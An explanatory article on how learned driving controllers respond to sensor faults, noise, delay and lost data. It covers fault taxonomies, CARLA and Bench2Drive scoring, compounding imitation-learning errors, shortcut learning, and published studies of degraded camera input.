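# How learned driving controllers cope with sensor failure, noisy inputs and lost communication

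## What is a learned driving controller, and which faults can reach it?

A learned driving controller is a neural network whose output steers, accelerates or brakes a vehicle. Instead of following hand-written rules, it learns to drive from recordings of human driving or by trial and error, usually in a simulator. Its inputs come from cameras, radar, lidar (a scanner that measures distance with laser pulses) and, in some designs, radio messages from other vehicles. Any of these inputs can become noisy, wrong, late or missing while the car is moving. Fault tolerance is the ability to keep driving safely, or to stop safely, when this happens.

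*A Survey of Deep Learning Applications to Autonomous Vehicle Control* (Kuutti, Bowden and colleagues, 2019) traces steering by neural network to ALVINN, a system from 1989. ALVINN took in a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels, passed it through four hidden neurons and chose among 30 steering directions. It steered for up to 22 miles without human intervention. The survey also criticises how little work had gone into fault tolerance.

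### Perception, control and three kinds of controller

Perception means working out what is around the car, including lanes, vehicles, pedestrians and free road. Control means deciding how the car responds. Many vehicles have a planning stage in between. *Potential Sources of Sensor Data Anomalies for Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhao, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual chain: perception gathers information, planning computes a trajectory, and control calculates the steering, throttle and brake commands to follow it. In a conventional "modular" vehicle, these are separate programs. Stanley, the car that won a desert race for driverless vehicles in 2005, ran about thirty such programs, according to *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2020). Engineers like this arrangement partly because they can trace a malfunction to the program that caused it.

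A learned controller replaces some or all of that chain. How much it replaces determines the form in which a sensor fault reaches it.

An end-to-end policy replaces nearly the whole driving pipeline. It maps raw camera or lidar data either to steering and throttle or to waypoints, which are positions for the car to pass through. A conventional controller then turns the waypoints into commands. The best-known early example is NVIDIA's steering network, which uses nine layers and about 250,000 parameters to turn a camera image into a steering angle. It drove a 10-mile highway test without human intervention, though Kuutti and colleagues point out that the measure excluded lane changes and turns. Later policies are much larger and often combine several cameras, or cameras and lidar. Many also build a top-down map internally. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues,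 2026) still counts these as end-to-end because training shapes the internal map around the final driving task. In all of these policies, the effects of a smeared lens or a dead pixel enter at the network's first layer.

Other planners start from a top-down view that separate perception software has prepared. ChauffeurNet, for instance, predicts waypoints from a drawn overhead picture of the scene, and PlanT works from a list of nearby objects plus the route. When a camera fails, such a planner receives a normal-looking scene with a car missing or in the wrong lane, rather than a black image.

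The smallest controllers take only a few numbers as input. A network that only manages speed typically needs the gap to the vehicle ahead and their difference in speed, which radar or lidar can measure. Adaptive cruise control (ACC) uses the same quantities, and its cooperative form, CACC, adds radio messages from other vehicles. These small networks take little compute to train and are easy to study. But with only two or three inputs, one bad number is a large part of the information the controller receives.

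### How the network learns to drive

Most end-to-end policies learn by imitation. Engineers record the sensor data and an expert driver's actions at each moment, then train the network to match those actions. This method does not require an explicit definition of good driving, but the network learns only from the situations in the recordings, and a fleet with working sensors will record no examples of driving with a broken one.

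In reinforcement learning, the network learns by driving. At each step it receives a description of the situation, picks an action and gets a numerical reward, which might be positive for progress and strongly negative for a collision. Training makes the network more likely to choose actions that raise the total reward over time. This takes many attempts, so most training happens in simulation, where sensors work perfectly unless someone programs faults into them.

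### Faults, sorted by what they do to the signal

ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, distinguishes between a fault, an error and a failure. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) uses the same terms. A fault is the abnormal condition, such as a cracked solder joint in the radar. An error is the resulting discrepancy, such as a radar reading of 42 metres when the true gap is 38. A failure is the end of the intended behaviour, so in this example the car no longer keeps its distance.

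Possenti and colleagues sort sensor faults by origin: hardware, environment, calibration, software, and combinations of these, such as a cracked lens that lets in moisture. This classification suits someone who has to repair the sensor, but the origin makes no difference to the controller, which receives only the signal. Zhao and colleagues note that one symptom can have several possible sources. A blurred picture, for example, may come from condensation or an out-of-focus lens.

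It is therefore more useful here to group faults by their effect on the signal. *Fast and Realistic Automated Scenario Simulations and Reporting* (Lambertini, Pini and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach with the software of a driverless racing car. Its tool sits between the car's programs and can delay, scale, shift, repeat or stop a message, or add noise to it. Deliberately corrupting inputs during a test to see how the system responds is called fault injection.

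In the table below, x(t) is the true reading at time t and y(t) is what the controller receives. The driving examples are illustrations.

| Fault | What the controller receives | Driving example |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | y(t) = x(t) + a new random error each time | The measured gap jumps between 28 and 32 m while the true gap stays at 30 m |
| Constant bias | y(t) = x(t) + b | The radar reads 3 m too long, so the car follows 3 m too close |
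| Drift | y(t) = x(t) + d(t), where d(t) grows slowly | A camera mount works loose and the lane appears a little further left each week |
| Frozen value | y(t) = x(s) at every time t after some moment s | The camera keeps delivering an empty crossing while a cyclist rides into it |
| Partial blockage | x(t) with a region missing | Mud on the lidar window hides cars that approach from the left |
| Complete loss | Nothing | A cable breaks and the front camera goes dead |
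| Delay | y(t) = x(t − k) | The brake lights ahead appear 0.8 s after they came on |
| Lost messages | Nothing at some times t, the true reading at others | The car ahead brakes hard and its radio warning never arrives |

*Numerical benchmark for damage identification in Structural Health Monitoring* (2026), which deals with sensors on buildings and bridges, uses several of the same categories and adds that a constant bias can be left by an earlier drift. It also lists wrong gain, where the signal is too strong or too weak by some factor. In a vehicle, a mix-up of units would cause this, and the error would grow with the reading.

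Delay is easy to underrate because each delayed frame is still sharp and correct for the moment it was captured, even though it now shows where things used to be. The injection tool that Possenti and colleagues built can delay camera and lidar data by one, two, four or eight frames, which is 0.1 to 0.8 seconds at ten frames per second. In 0.8 seconds, a car at an ordinary highway speed of 25 metres per second travels 20 metres.

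### Which faults are easy to notice

Complete loss of data is the easiest fault to detect. When data that should arrive ten times a second stops, a simple timer can raise the alarm. A timer can also detect lost radio messages if the sender transmits on a regular schedule. *Tureis* (2026), a paper about smart-home sensors, calls a fault that shuts the sensor down "fail-stop" and one that leaves it running but producing incorrect data "non-fail-stop".

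A fail-stop fault can turn into the other kind before it reaches the network. A typical neural network has a fixed number of inputs, and each needs a value at every step. When a sensor stops sending data, other software has to fill the gap. It may repeat the last good reading or write a zero, and either way the network receives what looks like data. Possenti and colleagues reproduce both cases, which they call "silent failure". Their tool repeats the last healthy camera frame, and for lidar and radar it supplies an empty point cloud or a frame of zeros.

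How bad this is depends on what a zero means for that input. A gap of zero metres means contact with the car ahead, so a basic plausibility check would reject it in moving traffic. A speed difference of zero means the car ahead is holding the same speed, which is the most common reading in steady traffic. A controller that receives it while the car ahead is braking gets no signal to slow down. An empty lidar scan falls between these two cases. On real roads the ground nearly always reflects some laser light, so a check on the number of points would catch the fault, but a network without that check may receive something very close to its usual input for a clear road.

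A frozen frame is harder to detect from the image alone, because the same image was valid a moment earlier. Detecting it requires a comparison with earlier frames, but a car waiting at a red light also produces near-identical frames. Bias and drift can pass every test on a single reading. Possenti and colleagues single out gradual calibration drift as especially treacherous, because the system keeps operating while its sensors slowly fall out of agreement with each other. Heavy noise is at least visible as scatter in the readings. Delay is visible in the timestamps if they are correct, but faulty timestamps are also on the list of software faults.

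### Two neighbouring problems

Research on adversarial robustness also deals with corrupted inputs, but there an attacker chooses the corruption. Tampuu and colleagues describe how small, carefully chosen changes to an input can cause a neural network to make a mistake. A fault such as a loose cable isn't designed to cause mistakes, and its effect need not be small. A black image is about as large a change as a camera can produce. Success against one problem is therefore weak evidence of success against the other. A network that tolerates random noise may still fail on a designed pattern of the same strength, and a network made robust to tiny designed patterns may never have been exposed to a missing camera.

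Generalisation is the ability to drive well in places and situations that training did not cover, where the sensors work and the input is accurate but unfamiliar. If correct sensor readings would restore good driving, the weakness is in fault tolerance; otherwise, it is in generalisation.

Weather complicates this distinction. Strictly speaking, fog is not a camera fault, and a separate standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise when working equipment cannot handle the conditions. Possenti and colleagues use "fault" more broadly, to include outside conditions that corrupt the sensor's output. The broader sense suits learned controllers because they receive the same washed-out image whether the cause is fog or a failing lens.

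### Open-loop tests, closed-loop tests and the driving score

An open-loop test runs the controller on recorded data. The network plans a path for each recorded moment, and the tester compares it with the path the human driver took, often by measuring the average distance between them in metres. The network's plan does not change the recording. If a tester freezes the camera, the planned path may bend towards the kerb, but the recorded car stays in its lane. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes such tests as cheap and reproducible but warns that they cannot measure how errors accumulate or whether the policy recovers from them.

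In a closed-loop test, run in a simulator or on a real vehicle, each of the controller's commands changes its next input. If the car drifts towards the kerb, the next camera image shows the kerb closer. Some tests are only partly closed-loop. In *DriveE2E* (2025), the tested car moves freely through a simulated scene, but all the other vehicles replay recorded tracks and do not react to it.

Much closed-loop research uses CARLA, an open-source driving simulator with a public leaderboard, and papers often report three of its metrics. Route completion is the percentage of the route the car covered. The infraction penalty, which many papers call the infraction score, starts at 1 and falls with each collision or traffic offence. The driving score is the product of the two, so a car that covers 80% of a route with an infraction penalty of 0.5 scores 80 × 0.5 = 40. The leaderboard averages the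 scores across all routes.

The formula behind the penalty factor has changed, which makes older and newer results hard to compare. Under CARLA Leaderboard's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0*, each infraction multiplies the score by a fixed factor: 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting a vehicle, 0.70 for running a red light. CARLA Leaderboard's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* has a gentler rule:

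penalty factor = 1 / (1 + sum of the coefficients of all infractions)

The coefficient is 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.70 for hitting a vehicle and 0.40 for running a red light. One pedestrian collision gives 0.5 under both rules. A second lowers this to 0.25 under the old rule and 0.33 under the new one.

*PlanT 2.0* (2025) describes how the driving score could fall under the old rule as a car completed more of the route, even at a constant rate of infractions. If a car hits another vehicle once in every fifth of the route, its score under the old rule after each fifth is 12, 14.4, 13.0, 10.4 and finally 7.8, so it would score highest by stopping after two fifths. Under the new rule, the same drive scores 11.8, 16.7, 19.4, 21.1 and 22.2. The CARLA Leaderboard changed the formula because stopping early had become a winning strategy.

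The new formula suits ordinary driving, but it can score a safe response to a sensor fault below an unsafe one. A car that loses its only camera 30% of the way along a route and stops safely scores at most 30, because the leaderboard ends the run after 180 simulated seconds without action. A second car that loses its camera at the same place, drives on, hits one vehicle and reaches the end scores 100 / 1.7, or about 59. Only the first car has shown fault tolerance in the sense defined above, yet it gets about half the score. Fault tests therefore need to report route completion and infractions alongside the driving score.

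The test software can affect results too. Bench2Drive, a CARLA benchmark of 220 short routes, reports a driving score and a success rate, which is the share of routes that a policy completes without any infraction. It can run under two protocols that treat slow driving differently, and *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) reports that one policy, Hydra-NeXt, scores 65.89 under one and 73.86 under the other. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Bench2Drive's default controller can replace a policy's own steering with an angle towards the next target point on the route. This is a bigger concern for fault injection, because if it happened while the camera was dead, the car might hold its course without any help from the policy under test.

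## Why can a small input error lead to a crash?

A small input error can lead to a crash because, in closed-loop driving, every command changes the next input, and a learned controller often performs worst in the situations its own mistakes create. An error of 20 centimetres in the controller's measured lane position is harmless if the controller corrects it a moment later.

### How errors compound

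An imitation-trained policy learns from recordings of good driving, which mostly show the road from near the middle of the lane. If a wrong steering command takes the car towards the kerb, the next camera image shows a view that is rare in the recordings. The next command is then more likely to be wrong too, and the car moves further out. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved that the resulting drop in performance has an upper bound that grows with the square of the task's length.

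Suppose a drive consists of T decisions, and each step has a cost between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible). Suppose also that, in the situations the expert driver gets into, the policy picks a different action from the expert with probability ε. Then:

expected cost of the policy ≤ expected cost of the expert + T²ε

Until its first mistake, the policy does exactly what the expert would do, so it faces the same situations as the expert, and the chance that the first mistake comes at any given step is at most about ε. After that mistake there is no guarantee, and each remaining step may add 1 to the total. The first mistake can come at any of T steps, and up to T bad steps can follow, so the total is at most T × ε × T.

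A one-minute drive at ten decisions a second has T = 600 steps. With an error rate ε of 1 in 10,000, the bound allows up to 36 steps of maximum cost, or 3.6 seconds. For a two-minute drive, it allows up to 144 steps, or 14.4 seconds. If mistakes had no effect on later inputs, as when a network labels unrelated photographs, the expected number of bad steps would be 0.06 in one minute and 0.12 in two. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the bound as the smaller of T and T²ε, because the total cost cannot exceed T. In this example, T²ε reaches T after 10,000 steps, or about 17 minutes, and for longer drives the bound is no lower than the maximum possible cost.

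Quadratic growth is a worst case that requires a task in which mistakes are hard to undo. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that such tasks exist, but they also prove a milder bound. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the policy errs at rate ε in the situations it gets into itself, the extra cost over T steps is at most uTε. On a wide, empty road, an expert can undo a nudge towards the kerb within a second, so u is small and the cost grows only in proportion to the length of the drive. Beside a lorry, the expert may be unable to undo the same nudge. The milder bound also depends on the policy having a low error rate in the situations it gets into itself, which plain imitation does not train for.

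Ross and colleagues tested this in a racing game, on a track floating in space that a kart can fall off. The policy steered five times a second from a 25-by-19-pixel image. Training the policy on more laps by a human driver did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were nearly all alike and taught it little about recovering. The researchers then let the policy drive, had the human supply the correct steering for the places it reached, and retrained it on all the data collected so far. After 15 rounds of this, the kart no longer fell off.

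The theorem counts each action as right or wrong, which suits a choice between buttons but not steering, where the predicted angle almost never equals the expert's exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that the error can then grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in a system that settles down by itself after a disturbance. Their result applies to smooth, deterministic policies that learn only from recordings, without knowing how the system responds to commands. It no longer holds if the expert's recordings are spread widely enough over the possible states. Policies that commit to several actions at once also did better in their simulations. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) finds that a policy which decides at every step, but from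 older states, gets the same theoretical benefit. In a car, however, such a policy would also react later when the car ahead brakes.

These theorems assume correct inputs, so the only errors are the network's own. A sensor fault adds further errors and can by itself start the drift away from the training data. If a camera freezes for a second and then recovers, the policy gets good images again, but the car may now be in a position that its training never covered. *PlanT 2.0* shows how abruptly a planner can fail in such a position. In a simulated scene where a parked vehicle pulls out, the researchers moved the planner's car closer and closer to that vehicle. The planned speed fell as the distance shrank to about 6 metres. At shorter distances, the planner planned to drive on at 36 km/h, straight into the vehicle, even though every object position it received was correct. Its training data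 contained no cut-in that late.

### What a lost sensor hides

Reinforcement learning usually starts from a model called a Markov decision process. Kuutti and colleagues define it by the possible states, the possible actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action, and a reward. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next, so a controller that receives the full state does not need a memory.

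No car on a real road receives the full state, so a partially observable Markov decision process describes its situation better than an ordinary Markov decision process. This model adds a set of observations and, for each state, the probability of each observation. The controller receives only the observation. A sensor failure doesn't change the traffic, but it makes many different states produce the same observation.

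Suppose the camera goes black as the car nears a crossing. A policy without memory responds only to the current input, so it has to act the same way whether the crossing was clear a moment ago or a cyclist was riding onto it. Suppose also that there is a cyclist one time in ten, and that the penalty is 1 for needless braking and 100 for hitting the cyclist. The average penalty is then 10 for always driving on and 0.9 for always braking. A policy that retains the last good image can brake only for the cyclist, with an average penalty close to zero. In general, the best action in a partially observable process depends on how likely each hidden state is given everything observed so far, not just the latest observation. However, memory quickly becomes less useful, because a new cyclist may have arrived after three seconds without a camera.

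Even when nothing is broken, a driving controller cannot observe some of the state. A single image does not show how fast the car is moving, so *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) gave its policy the car's speed as a separate input. The PlanT 2.0 planner does not receive the car's speed. When its developers raised the speed limit from 50 to 120 km/h in a scene with a crossing pedestrian, the planned stopping point moved closer to the pedestrian. They suspect that the planner uses the speed limit as a substitute for the car's speed.

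Hidden state also causes trouble when the expert has more information than the policy that learns from it. In CARLA, the expert is usually a program that reads the simulator's exact data, including pedestrians hidden from the car's cameras. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) restricted the expert to objects within the policy's camera view and made it drive more cautiously, for instance at night and in heavy rain. With the same network and amount of data, the policy's driving score rose from 22.51 to 34.05 on routes of about 2 km, but only from 83.56 to 84.94 on routes of about 150 metres. Because the researchers changed visibility and caution together, the gain does not isolate the effect of hidden state. Losing a sensor after training recreates the same mismatch, because the policy keeps driving with margins that were safe only for a car with more information.

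### Shortcuts and the inertia problem

Even when all sensors work, a policy may rely on one or two convenient inputs. Researchers call it causal confusion when a network depends on something that accompanies the right action in the recordings but is not the reason for it.

The best-known case in driving is the inertia problem. In recorded traffic, a car that is standing still, for example at a red light, is nearly always still standing a moment later. A network that receives its own speed can therefore accurately predict "no throttle" from a speed of zero, without using the traffic light. A car driven by such a network has trouble starting again after it stops. Codevilla and colleagues counted the test drives that failed because the car had applied no throttle for at least 8 seconds before time ran out. The share of drives that failed this way rose as they added training data. More of the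 same data could hardly help, because the shortcut is correct in nearly all of it.

To partly fix this, they added a second output that predicted the car's speed from the image, which trained the image-processing layers to detect visual signs of motion. In an unfamiliar town and weather, the success rate rose from 66% to 90% on empty streets and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, though some cars still got stuck.

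*Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) lists three shortcuts that later work has found: copying the expert's previous action, relying on the car's own motion, and steering by the target point, the next position on the route. Nguyen and colleagues observed the third in their baseline policy, which steered hard towards a target in the neighbouring lane regardless of traffic. A policy that steers mainly by target points could seem fault-tolerant to a tester, because it might stay on the road with a dead camera until something stood in its way.

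A controller can also use the car's own heading as a shortcut for judging whether the road is clear. PlanT 2.0 tests this by manually turning the car in scenes where oncoming traffic rules out passing an obstacle. When the car was turned about 10 to 15 degrees, its planned speed jumped to normal driving speed. In training, the expert had pulled out to pass only when the road was clear, so a turned car had always meant a clear road.

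Open-loop tests can reward shortcuts. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023) reports that a planner using only the car's own motion could match the best results on nuScenes, a public set of real driving recordings. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) describes a test in which removing the perception input left the scores almost unchanged. A failed camera would look harmless in such a test, so on-vehicle studies, such as one from Munich, are particularly valuable.

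Researchers explain these shortcuts in several ways. Tang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status*, attribute them to the network's design, because many planners mix the car's own motion into the top-down map early, and the planning layers can then rely on it directly. *DriveMLP* (2026) points to the training method. It trained the same small network by imitation and by reinforcement learning, and scored both versions in simulation on the nuPlan benchmark. Adding the car's own motion lowered the imitation-trained version's score from 54.90 to 53.64 and raised the reinforcement-trained version's from 78.79 to 90.38. So the input is not harmful in itself, and driving in a closed loop seems to teach a network to use it properly. But a policy that gains more than 11 points from one input may lose as much when that input fails.

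Giving the policy a memory is the obvious way to handle hidden state, but it lets the policy learn another shortcut. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes the "copycat problem", in which a policy that receives past observations learns to repeat its previous action. The paper also notes that the cause is disputed, since earlier work attributed such failures to the feedback described above rather than to confusion. The two causes are hard to separate in practice. *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) notes that each additional input variable spreads the training data more thinly, so the car more easily ends up in a combination of values that is rare in the training data.

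### A missing reading still arrives as a number

Each unit in a network's first layer computes a weighted sum:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

No value of x₂ means "unknown". When a zero replaces a lost reading, the term w₂x₂ vanishes, but the controller learned its other weights with that term present. The zero's meaning can also depend on where the software inserts it. Many systems subtract the average from each input. If the average speed in training was 10 m/s, a zero inserted before the subtraction means the car is standing still, while a zero inserted afterward means it is moving at 10 m/s.

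*CausalVAD* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how a wrong speed input affects VAD-tiny, a small camera-based planner, and the paper's own version of it, trained to rely less on shortcuts. The test was open-loop, on nuScenes, and the planner's error was its average distance from the human driver's path.

| Speed input | VAD-tiny: error | VAD-tiny: collisions | CausalVAD: error | CausalVAD: collisions |
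|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.74 m | 0.44% | 0.54 m | 0.11% |
| Half the true speed | 3.80 m | 0.99% | 2.84 m | 0.29% |
| 1.5 times the true speed | 4.08 m | 1.67% | 3.26 m | 0.88% |
| Zero | 6.94 m | 4.02% | 4.80 m | 1.20% |
| 100 m/s | 18.31 m | 11.62% | 6.01 m | 5.19% |

Tang and colleagues present the smaller errors on the right as evidence of robustness, which they are in absolute terms. But a speed input of zero makes the error about nine times larger in both planners. The new planner is clearly less sensitive in relative terms only at 100 m/s, where its error increases 11-fold, compared with 25-fold for the other planner. Not all of this sensitivity comes from a shortcut, because any planner needs the current speed to work out where the car will be in three seconds. The table does show that neither planner had an adequate defence against an absurd value. A one-line check outside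 the network would have rejected 100 m/s, which is 360 km/h.

An engineer could add a flag, an input that is 1 when the sensor works and 0 when it doesn't. The flag helps only if the network also trains with sensors switched off, as in sensor dropout training. If the sensor always worked during training, the flag was always 1, and its weight acted as a second copy of the constant b. Setting the flag to 0 then shifts z by an amount that training never connected with a missing sensor.

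### Illustration: following another car at 25 m/s

The numbers in this example are invented, and a simple rule stands in for the learned controller. The rule is:

desired gap = 2 m + 1 s × speed

Two cars are travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) with a gap of 27 metres between them. If the car ahead brakes and the follower can brake equally hard, the follower has 27 / 25 = 1.08 seconds to start braking before a collision becomes unavoidable.

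If a **constant bias** makes the range sensor read 5 metres too long, the controller holds the reading at 27 metres while the true gap is 22 metres, which cuts the time to respond to 0.88 seconds. The bias has no other effect at this speed. But if traffic gradually slows, the true gap stays 5 metres shorter than the rule requires. It reaches zero when both cars are travelling at 3 m/s, and the follower bumps into the car ahead.

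Now the sensor is accurate until its readings of the gap and relative speed freeze at 27 metres and zero, just as the car ahead starts to brake at 6 m/s². These readings satisfy the rule, so the follower stays at 25 m/s. After t seconds the true gap is 27 − 3t² metres, which reaches zero at t = 3 seconds. By then the car ahead has slowed to 7 m/s, and the follower hits it at a closing speed of 18 m/s, or about 65 km/h. A learned controller could respond to these familiar readings exactly as it did in training and still crash.

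Suppose a distance sensor delivers ten readings a second, each with random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, and the controller computes relative speed from the difference between consecutive readings. If the errors are independent, the difference has a typical error of 0.5 × √2 ≈ 0.71 metres, and dividing by the 0.1 seconds between readings gives a speed error of about 7 m/s. One second of braking at 6 m/s² changes the relative speed by only 6 m/s, so the noise can hide it. Radar can avoid this calculation by measuring relative speed directly, from the change in frequency of the reflected signal.

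Filtering would repair most of the noise, at the price of older information:

| How the controller computes relative speed | Typical random error | Average age of the estimate | Amount by which it lags while the car ahead brakes at 6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference over 0.1 s | 7.1 m/s | 0.05 s | 0.3 m/s |
| Difference over 0.5 s | 1.4 m/s | 0.25 s | 1.5 m/s |
| Difference over 1 s | 0.7 m/s | 0.5 s | 3 m/s |
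| Straight line fitted to 11 readings over 1 s | 0.5 m/s | 0.5 s | 3 m/s |

A half-second delay uses up nearly half of the follower's 1.08 seconds. With the 5-metre bias as well, only 0.38 seconds would remain. Filtering does not remove the bias, because the average of readings that are all 5 metres too long is also 5 metres too long. A frozen reading passes through the filter unchanged, and its lack of scatter makes it look like the output of an unusually good sensor.

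## How do driving policies respond to a degraded or failed camera or lidar?

Driving policies usually cope with small image defects, such as a dead pixel or faint stripes. They do much worse when a fault blurs or blackens the whole image, or when it hides the one vehicle or pedestrian they need to react to. Some planners slow down when they lose part of the view, but others plan to keep the same speed or go faster. Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulated faults, and much of it from open-loop tests.

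### Seventeen camera faults in a simulated town

*RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (Ceccarelli and Secci, 2020), an early study, lists 26 failures in five camera components. It uses failure modes and effects analysis, a standard engineering method for identifying how each component can fail, why, and with what effects. Engineers normally also rate each failure by its probability and severity, but Ceccarelli and Secci had no credible data for such ratings, so their list doesn't show how often each failure occurs.

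They then injected 17 fault settings into a closed-loop CARLA simulation. The policy predicted five waypoints from the car's speed and a 384-by-160-pixel image from its only camera. Each fault altered every frame of a drive. They tested each setting on 150 drives: 50 along a straight road, 50 with one turn, and 50 longer trips with several turns. The town had 50 other vehicles and 30 pedestrians. Including 150 fault-free drives, the total was 2,700 drives, or about 80 hours of simulated driving. A drive succeeded if the car reached its destination in time without hitting anything.

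| Camera component | Failures in the catalogue | Effect in the driving test |
|---|---|---|
| Lens | Wrong brightness, blur, failed vibration reduction, broken lens, dirt, flare, rain | Black image, strong blur and broken lens among the worst; dirt and rain in between |
| Lens and camera body | Condensation, ice, heat, sand, water, salt water, wind | Condensation among the worst; ice in between |
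| Camera body | Electrical overload | Not tested |
| Colour filter | Missing or failed filter | In between |
| Image sensor | Banding (parallel stripes), bright lines, dead pixels, dust spots | Banding and a single dead pixel almost harmless |
| Image processor | No output, or a missing step such as noise reduction or sharpening | Noise among the worst; other missing steps in between |

Without faults, the policy had 4 collisions in 150 drives. It had 5 with one dead pixel and 6 with banding, and differences this small could easily be chance. The effect of 200 dead pixels, about 0.3% of the image, is less clear. Ceccarelli and Secci describe the policy as robust to them, but also cite the collisions in that case as evidence that a small defect can affect driving.

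Most collisions happened in turns. Ceccarelli and Secci explain that a damaged image often still showed a vehicle directly ahead, which is enough to brake on a straight road, but had too little detail to work out a curved path. The longer trips, which had the most turns, also gave the car more time to crash.

In some drives, the car reached its destination even with a completely black camera image, mainly on straight roads, because it went straight ahead and nothing was in its way. A car that stopped when its camera went black would have run out of time and failed the test.

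The policy's developers had trained it on images with blur, noise, colour changes and missing pixels. Blur and noise were still among the worst faults, perhaps because the test versions were stronger. Ceccarelli and Secci also tried the same kinds of faults on six object detectors and got a different ranking. The detectors tolerated most scratched lenses, although a broken lens was among the worst faults for the driving policy. Most of the detectors found almost no cars in images without colour, which was not one of the policy's worst faults. A detector's score therefore poorly predicts how a fault will affect driving.

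### Small average errors can hide collisions

The 2020 policy was small, and the researchers tested it in only one town. More recent tests cover much larger planners, including vision-language-action models, which build on a network pretrained on images and text and output a planned path. *RoboDriveVLM* (Liao, Qi and colleagues, 2025) compared several planners in an open-loop test on nuScenes recordings. The researchers simulated darkness, excess brightness, snow, fog, rain and motion blur, each at three severities, on 5,689 frames. In the table below, UniAD and VAD are widely used camera-based planners without a language model. The other planners have one, and Liao and colleagues rebuilt two of them, DriveVLM and OpenEMMA, from the published descriptions.

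| Planner | Average error, clean | Average error, six faults | Collision rate, clean | Collision rate, six faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.66 m | 0.81–1.18 m | 0.13% | 0.35–1.18% |
| VAD | 0.72 m | 0.74–1.11 m | 0.22% | 0.30–0.89% |
| DriveVLM | 0.69 m | 0.77–0.86 m | 0.29% | 0.38–0.50% |
| OpenEMMA | 0.95 m | 1.08–1.10 m | 0.58% | 0.53–0.58% |
| RoboDriveVLM, cameras only | 0.43 m | 0.49–0.65 m | 0.18% | 0.21–0.31% |
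| RoboDriveVLM with lidar and radar | 0.39 m | 0.40–0.57 m | 0.14% | 0.16–0.25% |

Motion blur raised UniAD's average error by about half a metre, to a level close to OpenEMMA's, but it also raised UniAD's collision rate ninefold. Average error measures only the distance from the human driver's path, so a harmless half-metre deviation away from a parked car counts the same as one towards it, which can cause a collision.

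Liao and colleagues conclude that planners with a language model are more robust to sensor corruption. Their main measure divides the collision rate under a fault by the clean rate, which favours planners that already do badly on clean images. OpenEMMA's collision rate hardly changed under faults, but its rate on clean images was already higher than UniAD's in darkness, excess brightness or fog. OpenEMMA plans from a single image and five seconds of the car's past speed and curvature, so a degraded image may have little effect because the planner relies little on the image.

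A model's average error can also rise only slightly while its individual plans change a lot. *Lost in Fog* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) tested Alpamayo R1, a driving model with 10 billion parameters, open-loop on 1,996 recorded clips. Under the heaviest noise, the model's average distance from the human driver's path rose only from 2.00 to 2.30 metres, but 70.6% of its plans differed by more than 5 metres from the plan it had made for the same clip without noise.

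By the paper's formula, the 5-metre difference is the square root of the summed squared distances at all 64 points of the plan. This corresponds to a typical distance of 5 / √64, or about 0.6 metres, at each point, which is still enough to matter beside another vehicle. The average error misses much of this movement, because a plan can shift from one side of the human driver's path to the other without getting any further from it.

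*GWMDriveVLA* (2026) shows scenes in which the planner ReCogDrive-8B scores at least 90 out of 100 on the clean image but plans a collision once the image is corrupted. The paper uses a fixed rule to select scenes with this contrast, so they illustrate the failure but don't indicate how common it is.

### Partial damage and where it falls

Losing some cameras is much less harmful than losing all of them. *Bridging Past and Future* (2025) tested its planner, BridgeAD, in open loop on nuScenes. The average error was 0.59 metres and the collision rate 0.09% with every camera working, 0.68 metres and 0.22% with only the front view, and 2.76 metres and 1.83% with all images blank. Even with blank images, about 98% of plans were free of collisions, because a car that carries on as before rarely hits anything within the next few seconds.

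The position of the damage can matter more than its size. *Hidden Hazards* (Guo and Song, 2026) selected 691 nuScenes scenes with a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist ahead, close to the car's path. It placed simulated dirt or glare either over this hazard or at the same height on the far side of the image. It also simulated fog, rain and the overexposure that occurs when a car leaves a tunnel. The table gives the open-loop results for AutoVLA, a vision-language-action model that plans five seconds ahead from the latest four frames of three cameras.

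| Fault | Plans that collide | Change in average planned distance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.1% | – |
| Dirt over the hazard, all four frames | 20.9% | +0.64 m |
| The same dirt elsewhere, all four frames | 16.9% | −0.03 m |
| Strong glare over the hazard, all four frames | 20.9% | +0.85 m |
| The same glare, latest frame only | 16.6% | +0.87 m |
| Tunnel exit, latest frame only | 16.6% | +0.69 m |
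| Fog, all four frames | 20.2% | +0.07 m |
| Rain, all four frames | 16.6% | +0.32 m |

The high collision rate with no fault comes mostly from plans that keep the current speed towards a car that the human driver stopped behind. In nearly all these plans, the collision occurs more than three seconds into the plan, and in real driving the planner would replan many times before then. The differences between the rows are therefore more informative than the rates themselves.

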